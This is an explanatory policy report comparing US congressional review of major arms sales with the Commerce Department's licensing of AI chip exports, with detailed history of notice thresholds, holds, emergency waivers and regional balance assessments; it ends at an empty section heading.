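# Should large transfers of AI compute be reviewed like major arms sales?

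## Weapons exports and AI chip exports: who controls what

The United States controls exports of weapons and advanced computer chips under separate laws, which give Congress very different roles. The president must notify Congress before the government offers most foreign countries major weapons worth $14 million or more. Under the U.S. Code's *Reports and certifications to Congress on military exports*, Congress then has 30 days to pass a resolution to stop the sale. The Commerce Department can approve a sale of artificial intelligence (AI) chips without anyone notifying Congress first, even if the sale is worth billions of dollars. Khawam (2026) reported in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that Chinese firms wanted millions of chips worth tens of billions of dollars.

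That was the position on December 5, 2026, and it may soon change. On December 3, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) described new limits as something Congress was still considering. That week, committees of both chambers called in Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. On December 4, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defense bill. Neither chamber had yet voted on the package.

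Since December 2025, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill modeled on the arms-sale process, members of Congress have pressed the question of whether large transfers of AI chips should be reviewed like major arms sales. When the buyer is a rival such as China, the dispute is over whether the sale should happen at all and how much it would add to the rival's military strength. When the buyer is in a partner country, few people object to the sale itself, and the concerns are who will end up using the chips and how much a review would delay American sellers. Someone could sensibly want congressional review for sales to rivals but not for sales to partners, or the reverse.

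### What AI chips do

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers. Developers set those numbers by running vast amounts of data through the model, a process called training. Each answer the trained model produces takes further calculation, called inference. Both training and inference consist of huge amounts of simple arithmetic that a machine can do in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images on screens, suit that work far better than ordinary processors.

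"AI chip" here means a data-center processor, such as Nvidia's H200, that US rules control because of its performance. The main measure in those rules is total processing performance, which reflects how much arithmetic a chip can do each second. "Compute" is a broader term for the processing capacity, mostly specialized chips in data centers, that developers use to train and run models.

Governments treat these chips as strategic partly because so few places can make them. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design the leading products. TSMC in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing, and American, Japanese and Dutch firms build the machines that chip factories need. China has its own designers, including Huawei, but Khawam said the larger problem is that Chinese factories cannot make as many advanced chips as the country's AI companies want. Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national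 security adviser, has called this shortage the "central bottleneck" keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI.

The other reason is military use. Keith Self, a Republican congressman who cosponsored Mast's bill, argued in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) that chips able to train the most advanced models can also serve military targeting, mass surveillance and cyber operations. He cited no particular instance. Khawam was more specific, noting that the Defense Department classes Tencent, one of the most likely Chinese buyers, as a Chinese military company.

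People who favor selling to China also think the chips are strategic. David Sacks, as White House AI and crypto czar, defended sales by arguing that Chinese AI running on American hardware leaves the United States with leverage, while a ban pushes China to build its own chips. Beijing made a similar calculation in 2025 when it told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits, even though the companies were short of compute. Officials cited security, but Khawam thought they more likely wanted to protect domestic chipmakers and hold out for something better.

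### What counts as a transfer

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules for chip exports and decides license applications. Under its Export Administration Regulations (EAR), an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and a "transfer (in-country)" is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. People debating policy tend to use "transfer" for all three.

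The wider terms matter for chips because many of them never enter the United States. A processor can go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 730*, the EAR can still apply to a foreign-made item if it contains more than a minimum share of controlled American content, or if it is the direct product of certain American technology, software or factory equipment. American control over chips made in Taiwan depends heavily on the second provision.

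The terms "export" and "transfer" fit rented compute poorly. Through remote access, a company can pay to use chips in someone else's data center over a network. The company gains compute, but the chips' location and owner don't change.

### Two laws, two departments

| | Weapons | AI chips and other dual-use goods |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | Arms Export Control Act (AECA) | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) |
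| List of goods | US Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
| Rulebook | International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) | Export Administration Regulations (EAR) |
| Department in charge of licenses | State | Commerce, through BIS |
| Notice to Congress before a large sale | Required above set dollar values | Not required for AI chips as of December 5, 2026 |

Weapons leave the United States by two routes. In a foreign military sale, the US government sells to another government. In a direct commercial sale, an American company sells to a foreign buyer under a State Department license. The president must notify Congress of large sales by either route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024), though a Defense Department agency sends the notices for government sales and the State Department sends those for company sales. The notice for a company sale gives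 the destination country, the dollar amount and a description of the goods. As of November 11, 2026, the U.S. Code still set the threshold at $14 million for both routes. Congress has never blocked a sale through the resolution that the law provides, but it learns of large sales while there is still time to object.

The second system covers dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* lists the ten broad categories of the Commerce Control List, which range from nuclear materials to space vehicles. The first digit of each entry's code gives its category, so the entry for advanced AI chips, 3A090, falls under electronics. Commerce's rules, the EAR, also cover purely civilian products and some purely military ones that the State Department's rules leave out.

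The two systems overlap somewhat, because Commerce already notifies Congress of certain exports. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2024 that the department must do so before it issues some licenses for semiautomatic firearms worth $4 million or more. Major defense equipment in the "600 series", a group of military items on the Commerce list, also remains subject to the AECA's notice requirements. Commerce therefore knows how to give advance notice, and AI chips are not covered because no one has added them to the requirements.

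Officials also consider different factors under the two laws. Section 36 of the AECA lets the congressional committees request an evaluation of whether a proposed government-to-government sale would feed an arms race, support terrorism or make a conflict more likely, and of how it would change the relative military strength of countries in the region. Most of the list concerns the buyer, its neighbors and American security, with a few items on cost and American contractors.

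Congress began ECRA's statement of policy with the economy, directing the government to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary. The aims that follow are partly military. Controls should restrict items that would make a significant contribution to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US national security, and should preserve American military superiority. But Congress also declared that national security depends on American leadership in science and manufacturing, that this leadership requires American companies to be competitive in world markets, and that officials must keep checking whether controls are damaging that leadership. It also warned that controls imposed by the United States alone work less well on goods that buyers can easily get elsewhere.

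The statute calls for BIS officials to consider how a chip sale would affect Nvidia's market position and whether Huawei would fill the gap if the sale were blocked. They must equally consider what the sale would do for the buyer's armed forces. The president formally holds the power to decide, with the Secretary of Commerce acting on the president's behalf, and the law largely leaves the executive branch to weigh these concerns against each other.

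### Licenses, exceptions and embargoes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in its definitions as of August 2026, defines a license as an authorization it issues for a particular export, reexport or other regulated activity. A license exception is a standing permission in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that lets exporters who meet certain conditions ship goods without applying for the license they would otherwise need. For many other goods and destinations, no license is needed, and the exporter enters "no license required" in the shipping record. BIS has described the share of exports that need a license application as relatively small.

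Whether a sale needs a license depends on the item, its destination and who will use it. The EAR define the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods, which excludes freight agents and other intermediaries. If a distributor in one country buys servers to resell to a cloud company in another, the cloud company is the end user, so checking only the distributor is not enough.

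These categories matter for any plan for congressional review. The AECA requires notice to Congress at a specific step, either the government's formal offer or the granting of a license. A chip rule that copied it would apply only when an exporter had to apply for a license. Chips exported under a license exception would require no application, so officials would have no natural point at which to notify Congress.

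Export controls sort destination countries into lettered groups. According to Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations*, countries in Group A face the lightest controls, those in Group D raise particular foreign policy concerns, and those in Group E face comprehensive embargoes. Part of Group D, labeled D:5, lists the countries under a US arms embargo, a standing policy of refusing to let American weapons go to a country. China, Russia and Venezuela are on the list.

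The State Department decides which countries are on the US arms embargo list, and the Commerce Department updates its own list to match. When State removed Cambodia in November 2025, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) made the matching change to its rules, effective February 3, 2026. A diplomatic decision about weapons can therefore change how Commerce treats a country's purchases of civilian technology.

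Partner countries do not all get the same treatment. For the United Arab Emirates, a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* limits one license exception to a list of approved entities, so the government chooses among customers even in a country it considers acceptable.

Because the United States embargoes weapons sales to China, Congress reviews arms sales to friendly buyers but has no Chinese purchases to review. The emergency cases that the Congressional Research Service described, in which the executive branch bypassed the review period, involved Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Ukraine and Israel. In January 2026, however, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for H200 chip sales to China with case-by-case review, and such sales were still possible on those terms in early December. Mast's bill, as introduced, would give Congress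 notice of chip sales to China and a handful of other adversaries while speeding up exports to allies. It would therefore apply the arms-sale procedure to buyers that never reach it for weapons.

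## How Congress reviews a major arms sale

The procedure that Mast's bill would borrow starts with the State Department privately consulting a few senior members of Congress. No law requires this step, but much of the bargaining happens during it. Congress then receives a formal notice under section 36 of the AECA, which begins a waiting period of 15 or 30 days when Congress can try to stop the sale.

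Suppose a Gulf government wants to buy $500 million of air-defense missiles from the US government. It sends a request, and American officials work out what they are willing to sell. The State Department then confidentially describes the proposed sale to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Once the department has addressed their questions, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon office that manages government-to-government sales, sends Congress the formal notice. Thirty days later, unless a new law forbids the sale, the US government can issue a Letter of Offer and Acceptance, which becomes a contract between the two governments when the buyer signs it.

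A sale by an American company follows nearly the same path, except that the wait applies to the export license. The State Department also sends companies' license applications to the committees as soon as they arrive, but gives them no such early look at government sales.

The president formally notifies Congress of a major arms sale only after deciding that he is prepared to go ahead with it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The sale then proceeds unless Congress acts.

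### Which sales need a notice

The value at which a sale needs advance notice depends on the goods and the buyer.

| Type of sale | Most countries | NATO and five partners |
|---|---|---|
| Major defense equipment | $14 million | $25 million |
| Other defense articles and services | $50 million | $100 million |
| Design and construction services (government sales only) | $200 million | $300 million |
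| Firearms (company sales only) | $1 million | $1 million |
| Wait after formal notice | 30 days | 15 days |

The five partners are Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. Their higher thresholds apply only if the sale does not allow the equipment to go to a country outside the group. "Major defense equipment" means weapons that cost more than $50 million to develop or more than $200 million to produce.

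Congress learns about many smaller sales later, from a quarterly list of offers and licenses for major defense equipment worth $1 million or more. The president must send the list within 60 days after the quarter ends, and by then the buyer may well have signed.

Congress wrote the first threshold into law in 1974, at $25 million, and in 1976 added a lower one of $7 million for major defense equipment. In December 1981 it doubled both, and they have stayed at $50 million and $14 million since. Consumer prices are now about three and a half times what they were in 1981. Adjusted for inflation, the $14 million threshold would be about $50 million today, and the $50 million one about $175 million. The $200 million threshold for construction dates from 1980 and would now be well over $700 million. The thresholds for NATO and the five partners come from a 2002 law, and the lowest of them, $25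 million, would now be about $46 million.

Because nobody has adjusted the thresholds for inflation, Congress now gets notice of much smaller sales, in real terms, than it asked for in 1981. A batch of missiles that cost $5 million then, about a third of the threshold, would cost more than $17 million now and need a notice. Inflation has the same effect on any fixed dollar threshold, including one for chips.

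Members of the House have tried to raise the thresholds. In May 2025, Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced H.R. 3138, the *Foreign Military Sales Reform Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would raise the three main thresholds to $23 million, $83 million and $332 million, and those for allies to $42 million, $166 million and $500 million. The two thresholds set in 1981 would rise by only about a quarter as much as inflation would justify.

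Davidson's bill also tries to stop officials from splitting deals to avoid notifying Congress. The thresholds apply to a single letter of offer or contract, so an official could avoid a notice by turning one $40 million order into four orders of $10 million. The bill would order the State Department's inspector general to report on the practice and would forbid federal employees from knowingly taking part in it. A State Department employee who did so would be barred from federal employment and face a $100,000 penalty. The bill would not punish a company or a foreign buyer for dividing up its own orders. As of June 2026, the bill had not left the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 3138 (119th) Bill Overview*.

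A rival bill, H.R. 3613, sponsored by Ryan Zinke of Montana, got slightly further. The committee approved it by 27 votes to 23 in July 2025 (Shetty, 2025, *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight*). It would raise the $14 million threshold to $30 million, and the $25 million threshold to $105 million for NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The administration had asked only for $55 million or more for NATO allies. Colby Goodman of Transparency International U.S. called the bill one of the largest rollbacks of arms-sale oversight in 50 years and said it would not speed up sales because most delays arise inside the executive branch.

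Goodman's first complaint is fair about allies but less fair about other countries. The proposed $105 million threshold for allies is more than twice the 2002 figure in today's money, but the $30 million threshold for other countries would still be stricter, after inflation, than the one Congress chose in 1981. WTFVote's *Streamlining Foreign Military Sales Act of 2025* recorded no action on the bill after the committee vote. The House added some other arms-sale reforms to the defense bill it passed in December 2025, including two named in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *HFAC-Led Foreign Military Sales Reforms Pass in the NDAA* (2025). The U.S. Code still had the old thresholds in November 2026.

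### Tiered review and holds

The private stage goes back to February 1976, when the Defense Department promised Senator Hubert Humphrey in a letter that it would notify Congress of coming sales early and in classified form. In 2012 the State Department reorganized the practice and named it tiered review. The committees now learn of a sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer.

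In that time they can ask the State Department questions and press for changes. The most important members are the chair of each committee and its ranking member, who leads the minority party there. If any of these four objects, which is called a hold, the department normally waits. Tina Kaidanow, then an acting assistant secretary of state, told a House subcommittee in 2017 that the process is confidential to protect relations with the buyer. If a senator wants the Gulf government in the example to promise not to use the missiles in a neighbor's civil war, the two sides can settle that without a public dispute.

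A hold has no legal force. The State Department's inspector general wrote in 2020 that the department generally will not send Congress formal notice of a sale while a hold is in place, but is free to do so. Still, the Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* describes holds as one of the few practical ways Congress can influence a sale. A member can place a hold without a majority or floor time, while a resolution to block the sale needs both, and the president can veto it.

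### The formal notice

The notice for the missile sale would give the buyer, the price, the number of missiles, a description of them, and the branch of the US military or other agency making the offer. In it, the president would also have to explain how sensitive the technology is and why the sale is justified despite that sensitivity. The president must disclose any fee or commission paid to win the order and any offset agreement, in which the seller promises to buy goods from the customer's country in return.

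The committees can then request the fuller analysis described earlier, which covers the military balance in the region. For a sale by a company, they can demand less extra material. It covers the weapons' capabilities, the number of Americans who would have to go abroad to support them, the details of any offset agreement, and the sale's implications for arms control.

Most of the information in these notices is public. The president has to publish the unclassified text in the Federal Register, though he can classify the price and the details of the description if disclosure would clearly harm US security. Since February 2026, the State Department has also posted the notices for government sales on its website, according to DSCA's *Future Announcements of Major Arms Sales* (2026).

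The 30 days are calendar days and keep running when Congress is in recess. In the Senate, the count appears to begin only when the Congressional Record publishes the notice.

If officials improve a weapon's technology or capability before delivery, the president must report the change to Congress at least 45 days before the weapon ships. This requirement lasts for ten years after the first notice. In May 2026 the Congressional Record (2026) carried such a report about a sale to Bahrain that Congress was first notified of in May 2019. If an improvement to major defense equipment itself costs $14 million or more, the president must send a new notice, and the review period starts again. The chair and ranking member of either committee can also jointly request 30 days' warning before the goods in a government sale are shipped.

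Congress can pass an ordinary law blocking a sale at any time before delivery. Once the buyer has signed, though, such a law would break a contract. The United States might then owe money, and the buyer would have good reason to feel cheated.

### How a resolution of disapproval works

To stop the missile sale under the AECA's procedure, Congress would have to enact a joint resolution of disapproval within the 30 days. A majority of each chamber can pass the resolution, but the president, who has just proposed the sale, will almost certainly veto the resolution. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

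Blocking a sale used to be easier. The 1974 law let Congress do it with a concurrent resolution, which takes effect when both chambers pass it and never goes to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, a case unrelated to arms sales, that Congress must send a measure to the president for it to have legal force. Congress amended the AECA to comply in February 1986. A president who once needed one chamber on his side to save a sale can now veto the resolution, and needs only a third of one chamber plus one vote to sustain the veto.

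The Senate has rules that guarantee a vote. The Foreign Relations Committee has 10 calendar days to report on a resolution of disapproval, or five for government sales to NATO and the five partners. If it does not report in time, a senator who supports the resolution can move to take it from the committee, with at most an hour of debate on that motion. Debate on the resolution is limited to 10 hours, and senators cannot amend it. On most other legislation, opponents can hold up a vote until 60 senators agree to end debate. A resolution of disapproval needs only a simple majority at every step, and even a senator in the minority can force a recorded vote.

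In the House, a resolution gets priority on the floor only after the Foreign Affairs Committee has reported it. The AECA gives members no way to force a resolution out of the committee, so the committee's majority can prevent a vote by not acting on it.

The timetable is another obstacle. In 1986, the first year of the new rules, both chambers moved quickly to block a missile sale to Saudi Arabia, but they still used nearly all of the 30 days, passing a resolution 29 days after President Reagan proposed the sale. Reagan vetoed the resolution two weeks later, and the Senate voted on overriding the veto on day 58.

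### The record since 1974

Members of Congress had introduced 274 resolutions of disapproval by May 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022), and the total is probably nearer 300 now. None has blocked a sale. The count overstates how active Congress was, since senators introduced 61 of the resolutions on one day, September 7, 1976, and neither chamber passed any of those. Only 3 of the 172 concurrent resolutions got out of committee.

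Under the old rules, Congress came closest to blocking a sale in 1981, when Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia E-3A radar planes, known as AWACS, along with Sidewinder air-to-air missiles and refueling aircraft. The House voted 301 to 111 to block the sale. Reagan made written commitments about the sale before the Senate voted, and the Senate rejected the blocking resolution by 52 votes to 48. If three senators had switched sides, the resolution would have passed, and Reagan could not have vetoed it. In 1985 Congress passed a law requiring the president to certify that those commitments had been met before the planes could be delivered.

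Also in 1985, a joint resolution became law that delayed an arms sale to Jordan but did not prohibit it. It is the only one of the 102 joint resolutions on the Congressional Research Service's list that became law. Reagan then put off the sale until at least early 1986.

The 1986 sale to Saudi Arabia was originally for 1,700 Sidewinders, 100 Harpoon anti-ship missiles, 200 launchers for Stingers, which are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, and 600 Stinger reloads. The Senate voted 73 to 22 to block it and the House 356 to 62, both well over two thirds. Reagan vetoed the resolution on May 21 and told the Senate majority leader, Robert Dole, the same day that he would drop the Stingers. On June 5 the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, seven fewer votes than the resolution first received and one short of the number needed. The Sidewinders and Harpoons went ahead without the Stingers.

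In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to allow 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan without congressional review. *U.S. Arms Sales to the Middle East* (Sharp, Blanchard and Thomas, 2019) puts their possible value at more than $8 billion. One of them would have let Saudi Arabia, then fighting a war in Yemen, make parts for American precision-guided bombs. Seven senators from both parties introduced a resolution against each of the 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Arms Sales to the Middle East*. One of them, the Republican Lindsey Graham, worried about the precedent of going around Congress.

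The Senate passed all 22 resolutions on June 20, and the House passed three of them on July 17. President Trump vetoed the three a week later, and on July 29 the Senate failed to override him. The sales remained legal even though majorities in both chambers, one of them controlled by the president's own party, had voted against them. Under the rules that governed the 1981 vote, majorities like these would have been enough to block a sale.

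### Ignored holds and declared emergencies

An administration can get around Congress in two ways. It can ignore a hold, which breaks a custom but leaves the formal notice and the waiting period in place, or it can declare an emergency, which removes the waiting period.

In February 2025 the State Department went ahead with a package of about $8 billion in arms for Israel despite a hold by Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The package had been in tiered review longer than the usual 20 days, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Trump administration moves to send $8 billion in arms to Israel* (2025). Meeks accused the administration of sidelining Congress.

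*Administration acts to arm Israel*, a JNS opinion piece, defends the decision. Both Republican chairs supported the sales, and Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, had lifted her hold. The department had answered Meeks's questions and offered briefings, and one part of the package had been in review since October. On those facts, the administration has a case. A hold helps members get answers and changes, but a hold that one member keeps indefinitely amounts to a personal veto that no statute provides.

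Later cases are harder to defend that way. In 2025 the administration overrode another Meeks hold, on arms for the United Arab Emirates, a country accused of arming a militia in Sudan's civil war. In early 2026 Meeks said that officials had given him one hour's warning before formally notifying Congress of more than $6 billion in sales to Israel, according to Jewish Insider's *Meeks says Trump WH sidestepped congressional review on arms sale to Israel* (2026). *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Issues Statement* (2026), released by his office in June, made a similar complaint about more than $700 million in equipment for Turkey. Meeks is a party to the dispute, and the department may well describe these cases differently. But the custom depends on the executive branch's restraint, so it weakens each time officials ignore it without consequence.

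The law itself lets the president skip the waiting period by stating in the notice that an emergency requires the sale in the interests of national security. The notice must include a detailed justification, but section 36 does not define an emergency, and Congress does not have to agree that one exists. A separate law lets the president set aside the AECA for up to $750 million in cash sales a year, with a limit of $500 million for any one country. The president must first consult four committees and give them a written justification.

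Before 2019, presidents used the emergency waiver for sales to Israel, Kuwait, North Yemen and Saudi Arabia. The Biden administration used it at least five times, for sales of ammunition, rocket launchers and air-defense support to Ukraine and of tank and artillery rounds to Israel. In late February 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio used it to sell Israel bombs, guidance kits and bulldozers, worth just over $3 billion according to Defense Daily's *Trump Admin Bypasses Congress To Fast Track $3 Billion In Arms Sales*.

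After war with Iran began in 2026, Rubio sent Congress seven emergency notices in March alone: one for Israel, four for the United Arab Emirates, and one each for Jordan and Kuwait. In May, after a ceasefire had held for more than three weeks, the administration announced another $8.6 billion in sales to Israel, Qatar, Kuwait and the Emirates, according to Breaking Defense's *US clears $8.6 billion arms sales to Middle East countries* (2026). Nearly half of that was $4.01 billion to replenish Qatar's Patriot air defenses, according to Dawn's *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6 billion*. The emergency also covered Bahrain, so the new notice on its 2019 sale came without a new waiting period.

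Some of these sales were plausibly urgent, because Gulf states that had just come through a war in their region had reason to want air-defense missiles quickly. But the waiver saves only 30 days for a Gulf buyer and 15 for Israel, plus whatever remains of the private review. Responsible Statecraft's *Emergency waivers move arms for Israel, UAE to speed lane* reported that many of the weapons had not yet been built. In those cases the time saved matters much less, unless signing early secures a better place in the production queue. LEGIS1, a political data service, concluded from the record up to May 2026 that the administration was treating the waiver as routine. Seven notices in one month, against five in the Congressional Research Service's account of the whole Biden presidency, support that conclusion, although most of the seven came during a war.

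### What the review achieves

Congress has probably influenced arms sales more than the public cases show, although it has not blocked one by resolution in five decades of review. The Congressional Research Service credits Congress with changing the timing and contents of some sales, and thinks it may have persuaded presidents not to propose others. Nobody can count the sales that presidents never proposed, and the confidentiality of tiered review hides most of the bargaining over the rest.

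Those public cases suggest that a president makes concessions when Congress might block a sale. Reagan made his written commitments in 1981, when a simple majority could have stopped the sale, and dropped the Stingers in 1986, after two thirds of both chambers had voted against the sale. In 2019 opponents had majorities but not two thirds, and Trump vetoed their three resolutions.

One sale did collapse after members of Congress objected, though the formal procedure played little part. In March 2016 the Senate committee rejected an attempt to block the sale of eight F-16 fighters to Pakistan. But members also objected to letting Pakistan pay with American military aid, and the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money. The offer lapsed in late May, when Pakistan missed the deadline for accepting it. Congress had leverage because it controls the aid budget, and it would have no such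 leverage over a foreign cloud company paying for its own chips.

The system is most dependable as a source of information about sales. The administration must send Congress the formal notice even if it ignores a hold or declares an emergency. The president must tell Congress who is buying what and, in an emergency, explain why the sale cannot wait. A senator who objects can then force a vote, even when it is too late to stop the contract. Because of the notice requirement, anyone could learn in May 2026 that Qatar planned to spend $4.01 billion on its Patriot defenses.

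## Judging a sale's effect on the balance of power

The formal notice of a sale contains little about how the weapons would change the buyer's strength relative to its neighbors. The committees have to request the further analysis described earlier to get that information.

The U.S. Code lists 16 kinds of information that congressional committees can request about a government-to-government arms sale. The Secretary of State evaluates the risks of an arms race and of conflict, after consulting the Secretary of Defense and the intelligence chief. The president analyzes what the weapons would add to the buyer's forces and compares the countries of the region, including whether neighbors have similar weapons in similar numbers. The committees can also ask whether the buyer has enough trained people to use what it is buying, and whether it could buy something comparable elsewhere.

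To judge the effect of the $500 million missile sale to a Gulf government, reviewers would need to compare the buyer's air defenses with its neighbors' aircraft and missiles, before and after delivery. Even missiles that can only shoot down aircraft may lead a government to take more risks with its neighbors if it no longer fears retaliation. Reviewers would therefore need to understand the government as well as its equipment.

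The AECA does not define "relative military strengths" or specify a method for these analyses. An unfavorable finding has no legal consequence, so a president who concludes that a sale would unsettle the region can still propose it. When the seller is a company, the committees cannot demand the regional comparison.

### Israel's qualitative military edge

Since 2008, the AECA has required every notice of a sale to a Middle Eastern country other than Israel, by either route, to include a determination that the sale will not harm Israel's qualitative military edge. Israel has that edge if it can defeat any credible conventional threat from a state, a coalition or an armed group while suffering minimal damage and casualties, using sufficient numbers of weapons and command and intelligence systems that are technically better than its opponents'.

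In 2014, Congress added a requirement that the determination for major defense equipment explain how the sale would change the strategic and tactical balance in the region and how Israel could respond. Officials must also identify any new equipment or training Israel may need as a result, and any further security assurances the United States has made or Israel has requested. They can therefore approve an advanced weapon for one of Israel's neighbors and make up for it by giving Israel something better.

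The State Department prepares the determination, according to the Pentagon agency DSCA's instructions for drafting notices, *36(b) Congressional Notification Update* (2024). The instructions list these determinations among the attachments that officials may classify.

### The standard sentence

For most arms sales, the public gets one sentence on the balance of power. DSCA's *Policy Justification*, the template for the part of the notice that defends the sale, already includes that sentence, which says the sale "will not alter the basic military balance in the region." The template makes drafters choose between alternative statements on some other points, such as whether the buyer has asked for an offset agreement, but it has only this one for the military balance. A general instruction at the top does tell drafters to leave out any statement that is not true.

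The military service handling the sale writes the first draft of the judgment, DSCA checks it and the State Department approves it. Officials collect better evidence during this process. For some sales the US embassy assesses the buyer's request, and the senior American commander for the region is supposed to endorse the sale if the weapon would be the first of its kind in the country or region. Neither the assessment nor the endorsement goes to Congress with the notice, so the committees receive the conclusion and have to ask for the reasoning.

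In 2020 officials did drop the standard sentence, for a sale of F-35 stealth fighters to the United Arab Emirates.

### Two sales of the same fighter

On November 9, 2020, the first Trump administration notified Congress that it planned to sell the Emirates up to 50 F-35s for $10.4 billion. The Department of Defense's *Arms Sales Notification* (2020) called the sale a significant increase in capability that "will alter the regional military balance." The Defense Security Cooperation Agency described the armed drones in the same package in similar terms, because the sale would extend exports of such aircraft to the Gulf.

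This frankness did not slow the sale. According to the UAE Embassy's *Statement on Letters of Agreement for UAE Defense Package* (2021), the Senate rejected an attempt to block the package in December 2020, and the Emirates completed the paperwork on January 19, the day before President Biden took office. The package was worth about $23 billion. The embassy's *The UAE and the F-35* wrongly describes the December vote as approving the sales, when the Senate had only declined to block them.

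The Biden administration reviewed the package and confirmed in April 2021 that it would proceed, but the Emirates suspended the talks that December, objecting to American security conditions. In September 2026 Israel was still the only country in the Middle East flying the F-35, according to Al-Monitor's *US approves sale of 48 F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026).

The law also required officials to find that the Emirati sale would not harm Israel's military edge. This finding and the one about the region can both be true, since 50 stealth fighters could change the Emirates' position against Iran while leaving Israel able to defeat either country. The published notice includes only the finding about the region.

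President Trump said in November 2025 that he would sell the F-35 to Saudi Arabia, and the State Department approved the sale on September 17, 2026. The package of 48 aircraft and 49 engines would cost $24.3 billion. The US government said the sale would not alter the regional military balance, according to Ynet's *US approves potential $24.3 billion sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia* (2026).

So 50 F-35s for the Emirates would change the balance, but 48 for Saudi Arabia, their larger neighbor, would not. One possible defense is that Saudi Arabia already had a much bigger air force, so the new jets would add proportionally less. Another is that the 2026 war with Iran had changed the region's forces before the sale. I doubt either explanation is enough, because the F-35's main contribution is stealth, which no Arab air force has, but outsiders can't test them when the finding is only one sentence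 long.

Israel's position is also harder to judge than it was in 2020. *US moves ahead with $24.3 billion F-35 sale to Saudi Arabia* (i24NEWS, 2026) compared the proposed Saudi fleet with Israel's 50 F-35s and described the sale as a test of the American pledge. Israeli officials have voiced concern. Jonathan Ruhe of JINSA, a Washington group that supports close military ties with Israel, told The Jerusalem Post, in *Any Saudi F-35 sale must safeguard Israel’s military edge*, that Saudi Arabia should first prove its commitment to American-led regional security.

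Another worry about the Saudi sale is possible Chinese access to the jet's technology, which US intelligence had warned about, according to Ynet. Neither test covers this risk. China is outside the region, so even a perfect assessment of the Middle Eastern balance would leave it out.

Prices don't help in judging the balance of power either. Including support and equipment, the Emirati package costs about $208 million per aircraft and the Saudi one about $506 million, but the Saudi package is not two and a half times as threatening. A dollar threshold can still identify a sale that deserves a look.

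### How good the assessments are

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has checked whether officials carry out these reviews. Its *Persian Gulf* (2010) examined 28 arms sales to six Gulf states, 13 by the US government and 15 by companies. State Department officials told GAO that they assessed every request against the 12 criteria in the president's arms transfer policy, the first of which is regional stability, including the danger of an arms race. But they said they did not write the assessments down.

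The State Department could not show that its regional security office had reviewed two of the company sales, as department guidance required. One was $613 million of technical data and services for Qatari aircraft, and the other was a $133 million deal with Saudi Arabia. Both were large enough that the department had notified Congress. The department replied that the records were with earlier licenses, which did not satisfy GAO. The auditors did receive six of the eight required embassy assessments, and four of those six addressed every applicable criterion, including the likely reactions of neighboring countries.

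GAO chose the 28 cases partly for their size and sensitivity, so the failure rate may not apply to arms sales generally. Officials may also have assessed the effects of a sale without recording their reasoning. But without a written record, nobody can check years later whether their assessment was right.

GAO's *Conventional Arms Transfer Policy* (2019) was more favorable, finding that the State and Defense departments' review processes matched the policy's criteria. DSCA kept the State Department's regional stability review when it revised its instructions in 2026. GAO's finding is evidence that officials have a sensible procedure, but not that their forecasts are accurate.

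In 2018 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank and critic of arms sales, reviewed the results of more than $197 billion in major weapons and related support that the United States had sold to 167 countries since 2002. Its scholars concluded that the government had repeatedly armed countries in deadly conflicts when nobody could predict where the weapons would end up or how buyers would use them. If they are right, the problem is the forecasting itself, and better records would only partly fix it.

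### Two other ways to word the test

The European Union's 2008 Common Position on arms exports sets out eight criteria that member governments must apply, one of which is regional peace and stability. A government must refuse a license if there is a clear risk that the buyer would use the equipment aggressively against another country or to assert a territorial claim by force. This test depends more on the buyer's intentions than on its strength. Each government decides for itself whether a risk is clear, but if it finds one it must refuse the license, which the American analyses do not require.

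The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their export controls, aims to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of both conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its members exchange information but make their own licensing decisions, and they have never agreed on how much is destabilizing. Still, looking at accumulations suits chips better than reviewing each sale separately, because ten medium-sized orders can add up to as much compute as one huge order.

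### What a compute balance would compare

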